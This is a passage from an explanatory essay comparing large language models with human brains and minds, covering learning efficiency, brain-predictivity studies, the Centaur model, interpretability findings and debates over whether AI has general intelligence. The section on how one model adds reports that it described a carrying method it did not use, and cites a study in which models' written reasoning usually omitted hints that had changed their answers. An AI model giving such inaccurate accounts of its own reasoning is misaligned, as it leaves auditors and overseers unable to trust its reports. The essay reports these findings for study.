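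Neither conclusion follows from the number of bytes. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so most of those bytes repeat earlier ones. A page of text, by contrast, contains experience that a person has already condensed. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, so a large volume of visual data cannot be necessary for learning language.

The kind of experience may matter more than the amount. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* describes a study led by Felix Hill in which simulated agents learned to follow instructions and then received new combinations of familiar words. Agents that had learned by acting in a three-dimensional world got all the new combinations right, and did much better than agents that had learned from still images. But the same post reports little evidence from controlled experiments that contact with a physical world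 improves language models on language-only tests. The lack of a body may therefore limit a model less than LeCun's argument suggests when the work is done entirely in documents. This reasoning does not extend to jobs that involve judging the mood of a meeting or inspecting a building.

### Does it matter how long the learning took?

LLMs might end up as capable as humans even if they are poor learners. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue this in a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, where they also claim, based on behaviour, that today's systems already have general intelligence. They give the example of two chess masters who play equally well, though one needed ten years to reach that level and the other needed one. In their view, how efficiently someone learned is separate from how intelligent they are.

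In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Elisa Freschi quotes this reply and rejects it because she thinks the difference in data is far too large for the analogy to hold. She thinks the simplest explanation is that a baby recognises a pattern while an LLM relies on the sheer quantity of data. Another reader, David Duffy, accepts that children learn from much less data but asks why this should make the two processes incomparable.

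Freschi may be right about how the two learn, but this does not refute the chess comparison. If two players win equally often against the same range of opponents, their past study makes no difference to the result of the next game. But the comparison assumes that they have the same skill. Like the adding machine with its stored sums, a player who had memorised millions of games might match a master in familiar positions and play far worse in unfamiliar ones. Heavy dependence on data is therefore a reason to test a system on unfamiliar cases before calling it equally skilled.

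Chess also suits a system that needs many examples to learn, because the rules never change and a computer can play itself any number of times. A company cannot produce new court rulings that way. If only a few hundred examples of some kind of case exist, a system that needs a million will never reach the standard, however long its developers train it.

Many jobs also require continual learning. A new employee learns a client's preferences and the firm's practices from a handful of cases, and is less useful if that takes years. LLMs can do something similar without any change to their weights by using examples in their prompt, which developers call in-context learning. A model trained on trillions of words can often follow a new format after two or three examples.

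*What cognitive science can learn from AI* also describes an experiment by Allan Raventós, Mansheej Paul and colleagues that shows how slow training can produce a quick learner. The researchers gave a network a few pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, then had it predict the output for a new input. The rule changed from task to task. A network trained on only a few different rules acted as if no others were possible, and did badly on new ones. Once the variety in training passed a certain threshold, the network could also work out new rules, almost as well as the best possible statistical method.

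The chess comparison is strongest for systems like this, since their inefficient training is over and they learn new tasks quickly. But the new tasks in the experiment belonged to the same simple family as the old ones. It is harder to establish whether a model trained on text can learn an unfamiliar job in a particular firm as fast as a new colleague. The model also loses what it learns in context when the text is removed, unless someone stores the text and supplies it again.

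### What AI researchers expect from scaling

Many AI researchers doubt that scaling up current methods will be enough to reach AGI. A panel on the future of AI research surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely.

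The survey did not ask about brains, so this figure does not show that experts think machines cannot equal them, though people sometimes cite it that way. Respondents who thought that AI will surpass people within ten years, but through methods nobody has yet invented, would have answered "unlikely". So would those who expected companies to run out of good text or thought that networks need a better memory. The wording also leaves unclear what counts as a current approach. Much of the progress since then has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which some respondents may have regarded as scaling and others as something new.

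## Do AI systems and brains process information in the same way?

A network could learn from as little text as a child does and still work by different steps. Claims about output can be true even if the processes differ, as in the earlier example of the two pupils who add in different ways. But many researchers have compared activity inside networks with activity in brains, and some have taken a close match as a sign that the two work alike.

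The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between the task a system performs, the steps and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the steps. Process equivalence concerns only the steps and representations.

### How brains and networks are built

Artificial neural networks go back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a device that is either on or off. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts that they argued a network of such devices could carry out simple logical calculations. Engineers have since changed the design many times, usually to make it work better rather than to make it more like a brain.

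Most LLMs use the transformer, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017, and nothing in the brain is known to work the same way. A transformer turns each piece of text into a list of numbers and passes the list through a fixed series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares the piece with the earlier pieces in the prompt and brings in information from the ones most relevant to it.

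| | Human brain | Typical LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Brief pulses with variable timing, and slower chemical signals | Numbers, computed in a fixed order |
| Parts | Thousands of types of cell | A few types of unit, repeated many times |
| Direction of flow | Many loops, with later areas sending signals back to earlier ones | Forward through the layers; each piece of text the model writes then becomes part of its input |
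| Access to earlier material | A few items held in mind, and a memory of the gist | The exact wording of everything in the prompt |
| Learning | Connections keep changing throughout life | Training sets the weights, which then usually stay fixed |

Single neurons are also far more complicated than artificial units. None of these differences proves that AI systems and brains process information in different steps, but some make it likely. For example, a person who reads a 200-page contract has to decide what to remember, while an LLM whose context window fits the whole contract can compare a clause on page 190 directly with one on page 3.

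### Predicting brain activity from a network

Neuroscientists usually compare a network with a brain in four steps:

1. They show the same images or sentences to a network and to a person or animal. They record how strongly each neuron, or each small patch of brain, responds to each item, and save the outputs of the units in one layer of the network.
2. On most of the items, they fit a linear map from the units to the neuron. This means finding the weights w and the constant b for which w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + b comes closest to the neuron's response, where u₁, u₂ and so on are the outputs of the units.
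3. They use the same weights to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining items, and calculate the correlation between predicted and actual responses.
4. They correct the result for noise in the recordings.

Brain-Score, a widely used set of such tests, works this way. Its developers fit the map on 90% of the images, test it on the other 10%, and repeat this ten times with different divisions, according to *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019). They test areas including the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway that helps monkeys and people recognise objects.

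Researchers need the map between network and brain because no unit in the network corresponds to a particular neuron. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* explains that the network's features may not line up with the brain's even if both hold similar information. Researchers keep the map linear because a very flexible one could do the recognising itself, and its success would then be wrongly attributed to the network. *Quantifying the Brain Predictivity of Artificial Neural Networks With Nonlinear Response Mapping* objects that there is no evidence for a linear relation between units and neurons.

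A neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and this noise limits the score any model can get. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) uses recordings from two macaques that saw 22,248 images, plus a separate set of 100 test images shown about 30 times each. From these repeats, researchers can estimate the highest possible score, called the noise ceiling. Its median was 0.71 for one monkey and 0.83 for the other.

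Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, correct for noise as follows:

score = [r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)]² × 100%

Here r is the raw correlation, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the actual and the predicted responses. Each reliability would be 1 without noise. If r is 0.6, ρ₁ is 0.8 and ρ₂ is 1, the score is 0.36/0.8, or 45%. The network then accounts for 45% of the variation in the neuron's responses that isn't noise.

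### High scores for vision and language

In 2014, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues tested a network that had been trained to recognise objects in pictures, without any brain data. Linear combinations of its units accounted for about half of the variance in responses in the macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex. (A later review, *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, gives the figure as more than 54%.) Among the networks they compared, those that recognised objects better also tended to predict the neurons' responses better. This suggested that training on the right task might be enough to produce representations like the brain's.

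Predicting half the variance is better than it sounds, because one monkey's IT cortex predicts only about 60% of the variance in another's, even after correction for the limited number of recorded neurons.

The link between skill and resemblance later broke down. In 2023, Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues reported that as networks became more accurate at recognising objects, they had begun to predict responses in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex less well. Networks also seem to lack something that happens later in the brain's response. Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, recorded from two macaques while the animals either just looked at 1,320 images or had to tell apart the objects in them. The 38 networks tested predicted the neurons' responses less well during the task, and the loss was much greater 170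 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared than at 70 to 100 milliseconds. By the later period, signals have had time to travel round loops in the brain, which most of the networks that researchers test don't have.

For language, the best-known positive result is a 2021 study in *PNAS* by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues at MIT. They tested how well 43 language models could predict brain recordings from people who read or listened to sentences. The best models predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variance in some of the recordings. Interesting Engineering's *MIT researchers just discovered an AI mimicking the brain on its own* reported the study as a sign that AI was evolving in the same direction as nature.

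That figure is a share of the explainable variance only. In the main set of brain scans, the noise ceiling was a correlation of about 0.32, so only about 10% of the total variance (0.32²) was explainable. The best models came close to that ceiling, but nobody could tell from these recordings how well they would have predicted the remaining 90%.

In a stricter follow-up published in 2025, Badr AlKhamissi, Schrimpf and colleagues tracked language models of eight sizes through 34 stages of training. They used a larger set of brain recordings, on which no model came close to the ceiling. The match with the brain's language areas rose as the models learned grammar. It was less closely tied to the models' world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving later in training. In people, the language areas do little of the reasoning that a lawyer or an accountant needs, so even a perfect match there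 would leave most of the thinking in professional work uncompared.

### Predicting a network from brain activity

The standard test can overlook large parts of a network, because the linear map can give a weight of zero to any unit that doesn't help to predict the brain. A toy case shows how. Suppose that pictures vary in three independent ways:

- A is +1 if the picture shows an animal and −1 if it doesn't.
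- B is +1 if the object is large and −1 if it is small.
- C is +1 if the background has a fine texture and −1 if it has a coarse one.

A network has three units, with outputs A, B and C. A monkey has two neurons, and neither responds to texture. One neuron's response is A + B and the other's is A − B.

The sum of the network's first two units, A and B, gives one neuron's response, and their difference gives the other's. The network therefore predicts both neurons perfectly and would score 100% with or without its third unit, C. In the reverse direction, half the sum of the two neurons' responses gives A and half their difference gives B, but no combination of them predicts C, so the average score is 67%. If the network had seven more units for other things the monkey ignores, its forward score would still be 100%, but the reverse score would fall to 20%. The neurons of a second monkey that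 mixed A and B in different proportions would predict the first monkey's neurons perfectly, and vice versa.

Muzellec and Kar applied this test to real networks and macaques in *Reverse Predictivity* (2025). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 realistic images of ten kinds of object, including bears, cars, faces and chairs, against various backgrounds, and another 300 that showed the same objects as outlines, as drawings or in other artistic styles. An earlier conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, reports recordings from 288 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques.

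Networks with high forward scores explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons. But many of the networks' units could not be predicted from the neurons, like C in the toy case. Predictions from one monkey to the other worked about equally well in both directions. Muzellec and Kar conclude that the networks represent things that the monkeys' IT cortex does not.

The researchers call the predictable units "common" and the others "unique". In the conference abstract, they compared the most predictable tenth of the units with the least predictable tenth, using object-recognition results from 80 people and from macaques. The most predictable units gave better forecasts of which images people and monkeys would find hard. The features that networks share with the brain therefore seem to underlie the shared pattern of mistakes.

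Changes that raise the forward score can lower the reverse score. Muzellec's talk abstract, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, gives two examples, larger networks and better performance on a single task. It also reports that networks trained for several goals at once improved on both scores. In the toy case, a larger network would have more units for predicting the neurons, but it could also have more features like C.

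### Could the mismatch come from the test?

Electrodes at 288 sites pick up a tiny fraction of the neurons in IT cortex, so C might be in the monkey's brain but missing from the recordings. The comparison between monkeys is meant to account for this, because the recordings from both animals have the same limitation, but it doesn't do so entirely. If only a few neurons in each brain respond to C, the electrodes will probably miss them in both monkeys, and the two sets of recordings will still predict each other well. But the researchers can record every unit in the network, including any rare ones that respond to C.

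The linear map can also make similar systems look different. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images. A linear map between the final outputs of the copies' units gave only moderate scores, even though the totals that the units calculated before applying their fixed function matched closely. A map that took this function into account raised the scores and also distinguished better between layers.

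Thobani and colleagues propose first finding the strictest kind of map that works between real animals, then using it between animals and models, in both directions. A model passes if, by this measure, it is indistinguishable from another member of the species. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a similar standard, under which a model's internal activity must differ from a brain's no more than two brains differ from each other. These tests are fairer than requiring either a perfect match or a high score in one direction.

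Kostousov and colleagues found that developers can change the size of the mismatch. They used a network that had learned from unlabelled images, a type for which Muzellec and Kar had found an especially large asymmetry. Its reverse score was 12%. Without using any brain data, they then trained versions in which a few broad patterns accounted for more of the network's activity, and the reverse score rose to as much as 29%.

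They describe the drop in the forward score as modest, but their summary figures suggest it was larger. They combine the forward score F and the reverse score R into one number, 2FR/(F + R), which rose from about 20% to 31%. R rose from 12% to 29%, so if the averages satisfy this formula, F must have fallen from at least 44% to about 33%. The training therefore made the network easier to predict from the brain partly by making it worse at predicting the brain.

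All these studies concern networks that recognise objects, so they don't show whether LLMs have as many features that the brain's language areas lack. If LLMs do, the standard scores for them would not reveal it.

### Why prediction does not prove a shared mechanism

Olivia Guest, one of van Rooij's co-authors on Dr Ingenia's problem, and Andrea Martin examined the logic of such comparisons in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023). Many studies reason roughly as follows:

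1. If a network works as the brain does, its activity will predict the brain's activity.
2. Its activity predicts the brain's activity.
3. Therefore the network works as the brain does.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because something else could explain the successful prediction. A digital clock predicts the position of the hands on a mechanical one almost perfectly, but it contains no springs or gears. If premise 1 is true, we can conclude only that a network that fails to predict the brain doesn't work as the brain does.

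Most neuroscientists would answer that they treat good predictions as evidence, not proof. This is reasonable, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often networks that work differently from the brain would also predict well. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a network works like the brain, and a 90% chance that it would get a high score if it did. If only 5% of networks that work differently would score as high, a high score raises the probability that this one works like the brain from 10% to about 67%, or 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045). If 80% of them would, the probability rises only to about 11%, or 0.09/(0.09 + 0.72).

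Several studies suggest that high scores are easy to get. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) found that networks with very different designs all predicted human IT cortex well after training and fitting. Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones. The scores are therefore evidence that networks and brains both pick up structure in pictures, but they are a poor guide to which design resembles the brain.

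Language models given only the captions of pictures can predict how the human visual system responds to the pictures themselves, and some researchers took this to mean that language shapes human vision. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) compared four people with six macaques, using the same 1,000 captioned pictures, and found very similar patterns in both species, even though macaques have no language. A simpler explanation is that captions mention the objects in a picture, and the visual systems of both species respond to those objects.

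In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues looked for simple explanations of why LLMs can predict brain activity. They reanalysed recordings that Schrimpf's group had used and found a problem with how researchers had divided the sentences between fitting and testing. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading. When sentences from one passage were in both sets, a feature that recorded only how close in time two scans were predicted brain activity better than the LLMs did, and it accounted for most of the variance that the LLMs had explained.

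The researchers then kept neighbouring sentences together, so this trick no longer worked. For untrained LLMs, each sentence's length and its position in the passage explained the whole score. For trained LLMs, those two facts and a fixed list of numbers representing each word's meaning explained most of it. Other things LLMs do, such as working out how the words in a sentence fit together, added only a little. People respond to the meanings of words, so some of the match is real. But word lists of this kind are much older than LLMs, and nobody thinks they understand sentences as people do.

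### A model trained on human choices

Researchers can also train a model to behave like people, without looking for a match with the brain. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues did this with Centaur, which they presented in *Nature* in 2025. They trained Meta's LLM Llama 3.1 further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. The experiments included gambles, memory tests and learning tasks.

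The researchers tested Centaur on people whose records they had left out of the training. Its average error per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. The error is −ln p, the same measure that developers use to train LLMs, where p is the probability a model gave to the choice a person made. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of about 64% for Centaur and about 57% for the specialised models. Centaur also predicted people's choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example from spaceships to flying carpets. Its internal activity matched human brain scans better after the extra training, even though the training had included no scans.

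Binz and colleagues called Centaur a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. Jeffrey Bowers and other psychologists replied that a model can predict people's choices without working as people do, and they looked for tasks on which Centaur would behave differently from people. In a short-term memory test, Centaur recalled as many as 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. When asked to respond as quickly as possible, it gave reaction times of one millisecond, which no human nervous system could achieve. The digit test is more informative because an LLM can access the exact text of its prompt, so nothing in its design forces it to forget, and the extra training had not given Centaur a human memory limit.

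Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from Centaur's prompts or replaced them with a command to choose a particular option. A model that understood the command would have chosen that option. On some tasks, Centaur still predicted what people had done in the original experiment. It had apparently learned patterns in the records of choices that let it predict people's behavior without using the task instructions.

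Centaur may still help psychologists find better theories. Binz and colleagues took a simple, readable account of how people choose between two products and looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the account got wrong. They used these cases to improve the account until it predicted nearly as well as Centaur. The resulting short formula explains the behaviour, and Centaur only shows researchers how much is left to explain.

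### How one language model adds

Researchers can examine an LLM far more closely than a brain, since they can read every number in it and change any of them. In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced parts of the network with an approximation built from features, each active for a recognisable topic or pattern. They traced how these features affected one another, then checked the results by changing features in the original model.

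For example, when the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had reached "Austin" in two steps, much as a person might, rather than recalling a stored answer to the whole question.

They also gave the model 36 plus 59, the sum that the two pupils solved in different ways. The model used neither pupil's method. One group of features estimated the total, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, the only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95, so the model can combine the two results to get the answer without carrying a 1.

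When asked how it had got the answer, the model generated an explanation in which it had added in columns and carried the 1, as the first pupil did. Schoolbooks teach this method, and many explanations in the model's training text use it. The model had evidently learned to add and to explain addition as separate skills.

People are not always right about their own thinking either. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice. Even so, a pupil who has just carried a 1 can usually report it correctly, and the model could not.

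This matters for work that other people have to check. An auditor who asks an accountant how she arrived at a figure expects to learn where a mistake might be. An AI system's explanation may describe a plausible method that it didn't use, in which case the auditor has to check the figure independently. Recent models often write out their working before they answer, which helps because later steps can use what is already written, but the working can still leave things out. In another Anthropic study from 2025, researchers slipped hints into questions and examined cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working in only 25% of these cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may disclose such hints more often.

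The finding about addition comes from one model doing small sums. The Anthropic researchers said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied three smaller models in 2025 and found that they represented numbers as points on a spiral and added them by something like rotation. LLMs may therefore add differently from one another as well as from people.

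Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, takes a middle view that fits these results. She finds it "extremely unlikely" that AI does exactly what people do, but also "pretty unlikely" that the two processes have nothing in common (Rajpal, 2026, *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience*). In the example of 36 plus 59, the model and the first pupil have both learned that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, but they use that fact differently.

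### Will models of the brain explain it?

The disagreement over prediction and explanation has grown more practical as laboratories have started to train very large models on brain recordings. These are usually called foundation models, meaning large networks that learn from a broad range of data and can then serve many purposes. In April 2025, Eric Wang and colleagues published one trained on recordings of about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, it can predict responses to new kinds of images and works for new mice. Meta followed in March 2026 with TRIBE v2, which was trained on more than 1,000 hours of human brain scans and predicts such scans from video, sound and text.

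The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on models of this kind. In November 2026, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether a model that predicts brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether explaining it requires a model of the body as well.

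Supporters of these models see them mainly as instruments. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* calls the mouse model a "digital twin" of the visual cortex. Scientists can show the model far more images than a live animal would watch, then test only the most interesting ones on real mice. In IBM's *The brain in the machine*, Takuya Ito of IBM Research compares large AI models to a new imaging technology, and the makers of TRIBE v2 warn that experiments still have to confirm its predictions. Meta and IBM both have an interest in the success of large models, but calling the models instruments is a modest claim, because an instrument can be useful even if it works quite differently from the thing it measures.

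One objection is that replacing the brain with a network that nobody understands either may not advance science much. The essay *Why neural foundation models work* points out that Newton's laws are short enough to use in explaining to a child why he spins faster on a chair when he pulls in his arms. A model with a huge number of weights may never yield anything that people can reason with in this way. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) also treats prediction and understanding as separate goals.

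Another objection is that these models leave out the body. *Breaking the jar* argues that a brain receives information only through the senses and acts only through muscles and other organs, so the body's shape and limits are built into how the brain works. A mouse, for example, chooses where to look by moving its head and eyes. A model trained only on the responses of visual neurons might predict them very well and still miss what the mouse was trying to find out. This objection and Melanie Mitchell's similar one are both stronger for vision and movement than for work with documents.

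A large model can be a step toward an explanation, which partly answers the complaint about size. In a study published in *Nature* in February 2026, Benjamin Cowley and colleagues trained large networks to predict how neurons in the macaque visual cortex respond to images, then used them to produce much smaller ones. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* describes the result as far simpler than the leading models and much better at showing how the brain makes sense of what it sees. So far this has worked for neurons that respond to features of pictures, and it may be much harder for the parts of the brain that people use to plan a project or interpret a contract.

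## Do equal test scores show equal ability?

Nobody can compare every step in an LLM with every step in a brain, so most comparisons of people and machines use tests and score only the answers. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that good answers are enough evidence, and that current LLMs already have general intelligence comparable to a human's. Critics dispute both this standard of evidence and the tests.

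### Judging machines as people judge one another

Chen and colleagues start from the usual informal definition of AGI. Their argument has three steps:

1. People judge one another's general intelligence by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head.
2. A fair judge would apply the same standard to machines.
3. Current LLMs meet that standard.

They treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence, and they don't think any single test settles the matter. Instead they describe three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence, which Erika Johnson summarises for the University of California, where all four of them work:

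- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries.

In their view, the best LLMs have passed the Turing-test and expert levels. They don't require the superhuman level, because very few people ever reach it. They also don't require perfection, mastery of every subject, fast learning, a body or a humanlike design. They accept that LLMs make things up, but point out that people also have false memories and state them confidently.

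For the Turing-test level, Johnson cites a 2025 experiment in which each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at once and had to pick the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 instead 73% of the time. But the researchers, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, had told the model to act like a shy young person who uses slang. Without that instruction, judges picked it only 36% of the time. The instruction cannot have doubled the model's intelligence, so the test must partly measure how well a system can imitate a stranger online.

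Expert-level results, such as olympiad medals, are harder to dismiss because a system can't earn them by using slang. Some philosophers accept these results but deny that they show general intelligence. Will Conner, a reader of Daily Nous, suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to form and pursue new goals in unfamiliar situations. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it only answered questions. In paid work, the lack of such goals matters less for a tax adviser, who can do a lot of good by answering clients' questions, than for a manager, who has to notice problems that nobody has raised.

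The blog post *Turing cycles* objects to the question itself. It describes human-level intelligence as many interrelated abilities, so a system may have it in one sense and lack it in another. This fits knowledge work well, because an employer needs particular abilities and has no use for an overall verdict.

### The look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a more basic objection in the comments on Daily Nous. He wrote that a large enough look-up table could handle any task that a person can set and answer by keyboard, but nobody would call the table intelligent. Ned Block had described such a machine in 1981. Its programmers store every possible conversation, up to a fixed length, in which one side always replies sensibly. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It works like the adding machine with 8,100 stored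 sums, but on a vastly larger scale, and all the intelligence in its replies comes from the programmers.

A common reply is that nobody could build this table, just as nobody could list an answer for every possible legal case. Even if only ten words made sense at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-word conversations.

Maudlin answers that the size doesn't matter. Once we accept that an unintelligent system could behave well, how big it has to be is an open question. He thinks LLMs have settled that question by showing that an unintelligent system with mostly good outputs can be much smaller than the universe.

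Block's table proves that good behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence. But Chen and colleagues need only claim that it is good evidence of intelligence, and a machine that could not be built does little to weaken that claim. A real system cannot store every answer, so to handle a wide range of new questions it must use regularities in what it has learned. Maudlin's remark about LLMs also assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. When another reader asked whether any performance could change his mind, he said that output alone could not.

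Block's objection is therefore more about what the word "intelligence" means than about what machines can do, because a law firm that somehow had his table would still get excellent contracts from it.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the claim in *Nature* to functionalism. But functionalists can agree with Maudlin about the table, just as most would deny that the adding machine adds as a pupil does. The table is a better objection to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is nothing more than behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways.

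In John Searle's Chinese room, a related thought experiment from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers that a native speaker would find perfectly good. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because the man runs one and still doesn't understand Chinese. Critics reply that the whole system of man, rules and notes might understand it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and still know no Chinese. The thought experiment assumes that the answers are good, so it bears on whether a machine understands a contract but not on whether it can draft one.

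### Does it matter where the answers came from?

Maudlin's other argument is about evidence. When a person answers well, we call them intelligent partly because we know that an ordinary human brain produced the answer without help from a phone. He compares judging intelligence to judging fruit in a shop. A quick look is normally enough, but not for someone who knows that many people have worked hard to make convincing imitations.

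The point is sound. Suppose, for example, that 90% of the people who understand a subject pass an exam in it, compared with 1% of those who don't. Someone who understands the subject is then 90 times as likely to pass as someone who doesn't. If candidates can use their phones, perhaps half of those who don't understand will pass too, and the ratio falls to 1.8. An LLM has read far more past papers and model answers than any student, so its pass is weaker evidence of understanding than a student's.

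Chen and colleagues can accept this and ask for better exams. Setting questions whose answers nobody can look up stops people from cheating with phones, and it works for machines too. Knowing how developers made a system helps testers guess how it might cheat, but it doesn't show that the system did cheat, or that it would fail a test that made cheating impossible.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues compare the outputs of people and LLMs as if both were black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Engineers built LLMs and know their operating principle, the statistical prediction of the next piece of text. In his view, this principle explains an LLM's behaviour, so there is no need to suppose that the LLM is intelligent. To establish AGI, he says, someone would have to show behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully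 explain.

This standard would rule out any machine, however capable, because a machine's mechanism fully explains its behaviour. If neuroscientists fully explained the brain, people would not count as intelligent either. Vannacci could define intelligence as whatever people have, but then a full explanation would not rule it out, and he would need another reason to deny it to machines.

We can also know that an LLM predicts the next piece of text without knowing how it does so. Anthropic's researchers had to examine the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku to discover that it identified Texas as a step towards answering "Austin". Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* commentary, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

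Readers of *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, had a similar dispute. Some held that LLMs can only interpolate, or fill gaps between examples they have seen, and that original work requires them to extrapolate, or go beyond those examples. Another reader answered that the distinction is hard to apply. With two measurements, such as height and weight, a new person usually falls somewhere among the people already measured. With thousands of measurements, almost every new case lies outside the range of earlier ones in some direction, so almost everything a network does with new inputs counts as extrapolation.

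### What a test measures

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A vocabulary test has high construct validity if people who score well also know many words that were not on it. Researchers have to check this, usually by comparing scores on the test with scores on other tests and with what people do outside the test.

Many human tests work well because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor called *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the debate about general intelligence in AI has largely ignored research on *g*. A law firm can hire on exam results because almost everyone who passes can also do things the exam doesn't test, such as remember last week's meeting, count the pages in a file and notice when a document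 is missing. A machine trained on legal text may pass the same exam without being able to do any of them.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, expands their reply in *Nature*. It describes how some models stayed accurate on medical tests even when key inputs, such as images, were missing, but became unreliable after minor changes to the questions. A doctor who gave correct diagnoses without seeing the X-rays would arouse suspicion. The models had probably picked up hints in the wording, so their scores measured something other than the ability to read an X-ray.

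In another study they cite, LLMs often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts. For a fact-checking firm, this difference could matter more than the overall rate of agreement.

Behaviour can be strong evidence about the process behind it if we observe a wide and well-chosen set, though a narrow set is weak evidence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour on its own gives no evidence about whether the underlying process supports judgement or reliable generalisation, but their own example suggests otherwise. They found the difference between people and models by watching how each behaved when the evidence was poor, just as a teacher can tell two pupils' methods apart by their mistakes.

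Brian Leiter, who runs Leiter Reports, says that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges' written opinions mention only legal rules and relevant facts, but some of their real reasons concern social policy or politics. A model that learns from those opinions may therefore do very well on a law exam and poorly at predicting how an appeal court will rule. Other readers replied that developers now train models on much more than existing text, and that a lack of information is not a lack of intelligence. A lack of either would still harm a client who relied on the model to decide whether to appeal.

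Test scores can also understate a system's ability. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that test takers may fail because the procedure is unfamiliar or because they have trouble perceiving the material.

### Ten abilities and one score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. They base their measure on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human test results and which underlies most modern IQ tests. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those.

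The researchers chose ten broad abilities, adapted human tests of each for machines, and scored each ability out of 10. The scores add up to a percentage.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
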